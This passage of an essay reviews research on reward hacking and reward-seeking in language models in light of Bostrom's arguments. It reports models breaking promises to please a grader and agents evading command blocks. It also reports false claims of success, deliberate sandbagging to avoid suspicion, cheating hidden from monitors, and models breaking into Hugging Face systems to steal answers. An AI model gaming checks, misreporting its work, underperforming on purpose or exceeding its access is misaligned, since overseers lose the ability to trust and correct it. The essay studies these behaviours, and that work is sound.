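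None of this shows what the models are aiming at. A model that wants to do what its developers intend and a model that wants to please whatever scores it will behave identically, as long as the scoring rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run of o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they did the following:

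1. They made two copies of it.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that swapped these preferences.
4. They gave both copies a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish the job.

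They could have put the grader's preferences in the instructions instead, but the model might not have believed them, or might have recognised a test and behaved accordingly. With about 300 attempts in each condition, the copies broke their promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

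The gap grows from 16 percentage points to 78. In terms of odds, the belief makes the early checkpoint about twice as likely to break its promise, and the late one

$\dfrac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91} \approx 68$

times as likely. When its beliefs about the grader and the leadership conflicted, the late checkpoint mostly did what it thought the grader wanted.

The documents didn't teach the model to break promises, because it had done so about as often before reading them. Its behaviour changed because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer could simply reward honesty, but the 9% is only limited reassurance because the model's honesty seems to depend on who is marking. The model might stop being honest once it decided that nobody was marking its work.

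A second set of experiments used minor style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Højmark and colleagues set four authorities against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary European law. This required 36 retrained copies of each of four checkpoints, to cover three style questions, six pairs and two directions. The grader's influence grew over training, while the balance between the other authorities changed little. That counts against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uneven in the others.

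They also tried the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack programming tests. On short programming tasks, one model's average tendency to favor the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and the other's from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up a more general tendency to favor the grader.

All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The released version had safety training and may behave differently. Retraining a model on false documents could also change it in ways nobody noticed. Still, no earlier experiment had tested so directly whether a system that knows what its developers want will pursue reward instead.

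### When cheating spreads to other conduct

In Bostrom's story the machine does terrible things because they serve its goal. Language models that learn to cheat on a task can also misbehave in ways unrelated to that task. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to hack its rewards became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to Rogero's summary, training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting to it would have missed the problem.

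A stranger remedy, "inoculation prompting", worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model may still hack, but it is then following instructions, and much less of the other misconduct appears. Researchers don't really understand why this works. Later work has found gaps in the method, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended it only alongside other precautions.

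The remedy doesn't fit well with the reply that the genie knows but doesn't care. Permission would have made no difference to the boat in CoastRunners, whose score was the same either way, but it does affect a language model, apparently because the model's understanding of what people want affects what it learns from its own behaviour. In Bostrom's account, a machine would use that understanding only to serve a goal it already had. In these models it seems to help shape the goal, which gives developers a way to influence the goal that he didn't describe. It also creates a new risk, since a small dishonesty that developers reward by accident can turn into a larger one.

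### Do more capable models cheat more?

Taylor and colleagues in 2016, and Krakovna and colleagues in 2020, expected a better optimiser to be more likely to exploit a faulty objective. The tests of this collected in Rogero's report gave conflicting results. The programming company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

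One reason for the disagreement may be that a capable model has less need to cheat. Say that a model solves a fraction *s* of its tasks honestly and cheats on a fraction *c* of the rest, so that it cheats on *c*(1 − *s*) of them altogether. With invented figures:

| Model | Solves honestly | Cheats when stuck | Cheats overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Stronger | 80% | 90% | 18% |

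The stronger model looks better behaved, but it is much more likely to cheat when it can't do the work, so it would lose its advantage on harder tasks. This agrees with the report's finding that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start when the tasks get harder. Developers also train against cheating with varying success, which might explain why the exceptions are grouped by developer.

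Rogero is more confident that cheating has become more sophisticated, and that models often look for another route when one is closed. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands that gave its agents access to the programming site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Krakovna's list had contained few such cases, and they are the best evidence that designers cannot always solve the problem by closing the loophole.

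The report also covers cheating outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, examined records of people using coding agents for real work, without trying to provoke bad behaviour. It found high rates of false claims of success and of attempts to weaken review, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

### The genie comes back

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safety filters for the test and tried to keep the models off the internet.

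Soon after the incident, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan discussed it in a newspaper article, *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*. They treat it as an old story, comparing it to King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and wishes granted by genies. They also give everyday examples, such as an agent that is told to save money on your phone plan and cancels it. They don't use Bostrom's term, but they describe much the same failure.

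They call the gap between what people say and what they mean the "Genie coefficient", and want developers to measure it and compete to reduce it. They write that no benchmark scores whether a system does what its user meant, though Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had published tests of roughly this kind two months earlier. The definition also leaves out cases where a system disregards a clear instruction. When METR told o3 in plain words not to cheat, there was hardly any gap between what METR said and what it meant, but o3 still planned to cheat.

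Meanwhile MIRI, whose researchers had told stories about genies for years, called its September report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. Its history begins with the circling boat, and most of its evidence comes from benchmarks and companies' own documents. Rogero defines reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly. Rogero applies the term even to a medical program that involved no reinforcement learning, which learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

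Other researchers have tried to keep the terms apart. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call cheating after training "deployment-time specification gaming", whether or not the model learned it from a faulty reward. METR follows common usage and calls this reward hacking, but notes that the models get no reward for it. Højmark and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for cheating itself, and "reward-seeking" for the disposition to do whatever the model expects the grader to reward. Their distinction is the most useful of these, because a model can learn one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without being reward-seeking in general, and a strongly reward-seeking model may behave perfectly while the grading is good.

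### How much of Bostrom's argument has evidence now?

Language models have provided the first real evidence for Bostrom's third claim, that a machine may know what people meant and still not do it. In 2016 this was a thought experiment. o3's answers to METR's questions and the experiments with invented documents now support it, though inoculation prompting shows that what models know about people's intentions sometimes does affect their behavior. The evidence for his first two claims has also grown. Models reach high scores against the wishes of the people who set the task, by routes that careful engineers failed to anticipate. But they often pursue a score rather than the goal in their instructions, so "perverse instantiation" describes them only loosely.

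The evidence on whether the behavior of early systems gives any warning is mixed. METR found o3's cheating blatant, since the model usually explained what it was doing and its programs failed in obvious ways. Researchers in 2025 therefore had plenty of warning from systems too weak to take over. Amodei had hoped for such warning in 2016, while Yudkowsky had doubted it would come.

The warnings may become harder to detect. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) restated older arguments about dangerous AI in terms of current training methods. They predicted "situationally-aware reward hacking", in which a model behaves well most of the time and exploits its reward only where it expects nobody to notice. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn but doesn't require a plan to seize power. Højmark and colleagues cite a later, similar case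 from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Attempts to stop cheating can make it harder to detect. OpenAI found that when it penalised models for reasoning openly about cheating, they could learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore warns that if blatant reward hacking disappears, people should check more carefully before concluding that all reward hacking has stopped.

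There is still no direct evidence that the result would be catastrophic and beyond correction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that reward hacking is a real and concerning risk, but see "a huge difference" between that and human extinction. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in a book that developers will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe, they say that AI will probably pass through many intermediate stages. At these stages it might be as powerful as a large company, which is hard to control but can't conquer the world. People can find and fix faults at each stage, just as OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

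All three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument is still reasonable, and the record so far mostly supports it. Even after the attack on Hugging Face, the two companies could work together to deal with it. But fixing faults one at a time works only if people notice the faults and the fixes last. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months before the company found out, and they found a new way to misuse the system within days of the repair.
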